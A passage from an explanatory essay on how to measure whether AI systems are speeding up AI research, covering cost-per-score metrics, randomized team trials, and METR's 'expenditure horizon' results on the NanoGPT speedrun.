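More than one mechanism may be operating. Reasoning training may well have produced the coding assistants that now speed up research, in which case the second mechanism started the third. The aim should be to estimate how much each mechanism contributes, as Holmes and colleagues tried to do for the two sources of bacterial resistance.

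The cost of reaching a fixed score, such as 150, is particularly useful because it can be compared from year to year even if we don't know whether a rise from 140 to 150 is the same size as a rise from 150 to 160. A developer would have to count the labour and the failed experiments as well as the final training run. The test questions would also have to stay out of the training data, or the cost could fall simply because models had been trained on the answers.

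The most direct test of the loop would be for a company to randomly assign teams to use either the newest AI or an older one for several months, then compare how much each team reduced the cost of reaching a fixed score. Asking the staff wouldn't be enough, because an earlier METR study found that programmers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. The company would have to repeat the experiment with each new generation of AI, since a constant benefit implies a one-off gain in speed. Companies have reason to refuse, because the teams using older AI might fall behind.

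The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a cheaper approach that METR has tried. The "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an AI system and human researchers achieve the same improvement. The AI is better value than people only below that budget. METR applied this to the NanoGPT speedrun, where it estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed. Starting from a record set in March 2026, six AI models had expenditure horizons between zero and $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 made training about 1 per cent faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5 per cent.

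If a loop is gaining strength, this budget should grow rapidly from one generation to the next, before benchmark scores accelerate much further. But two useful results from six models are too few to establish a trend, and the speedrun would still miss improvements whose benefit grows with scale.
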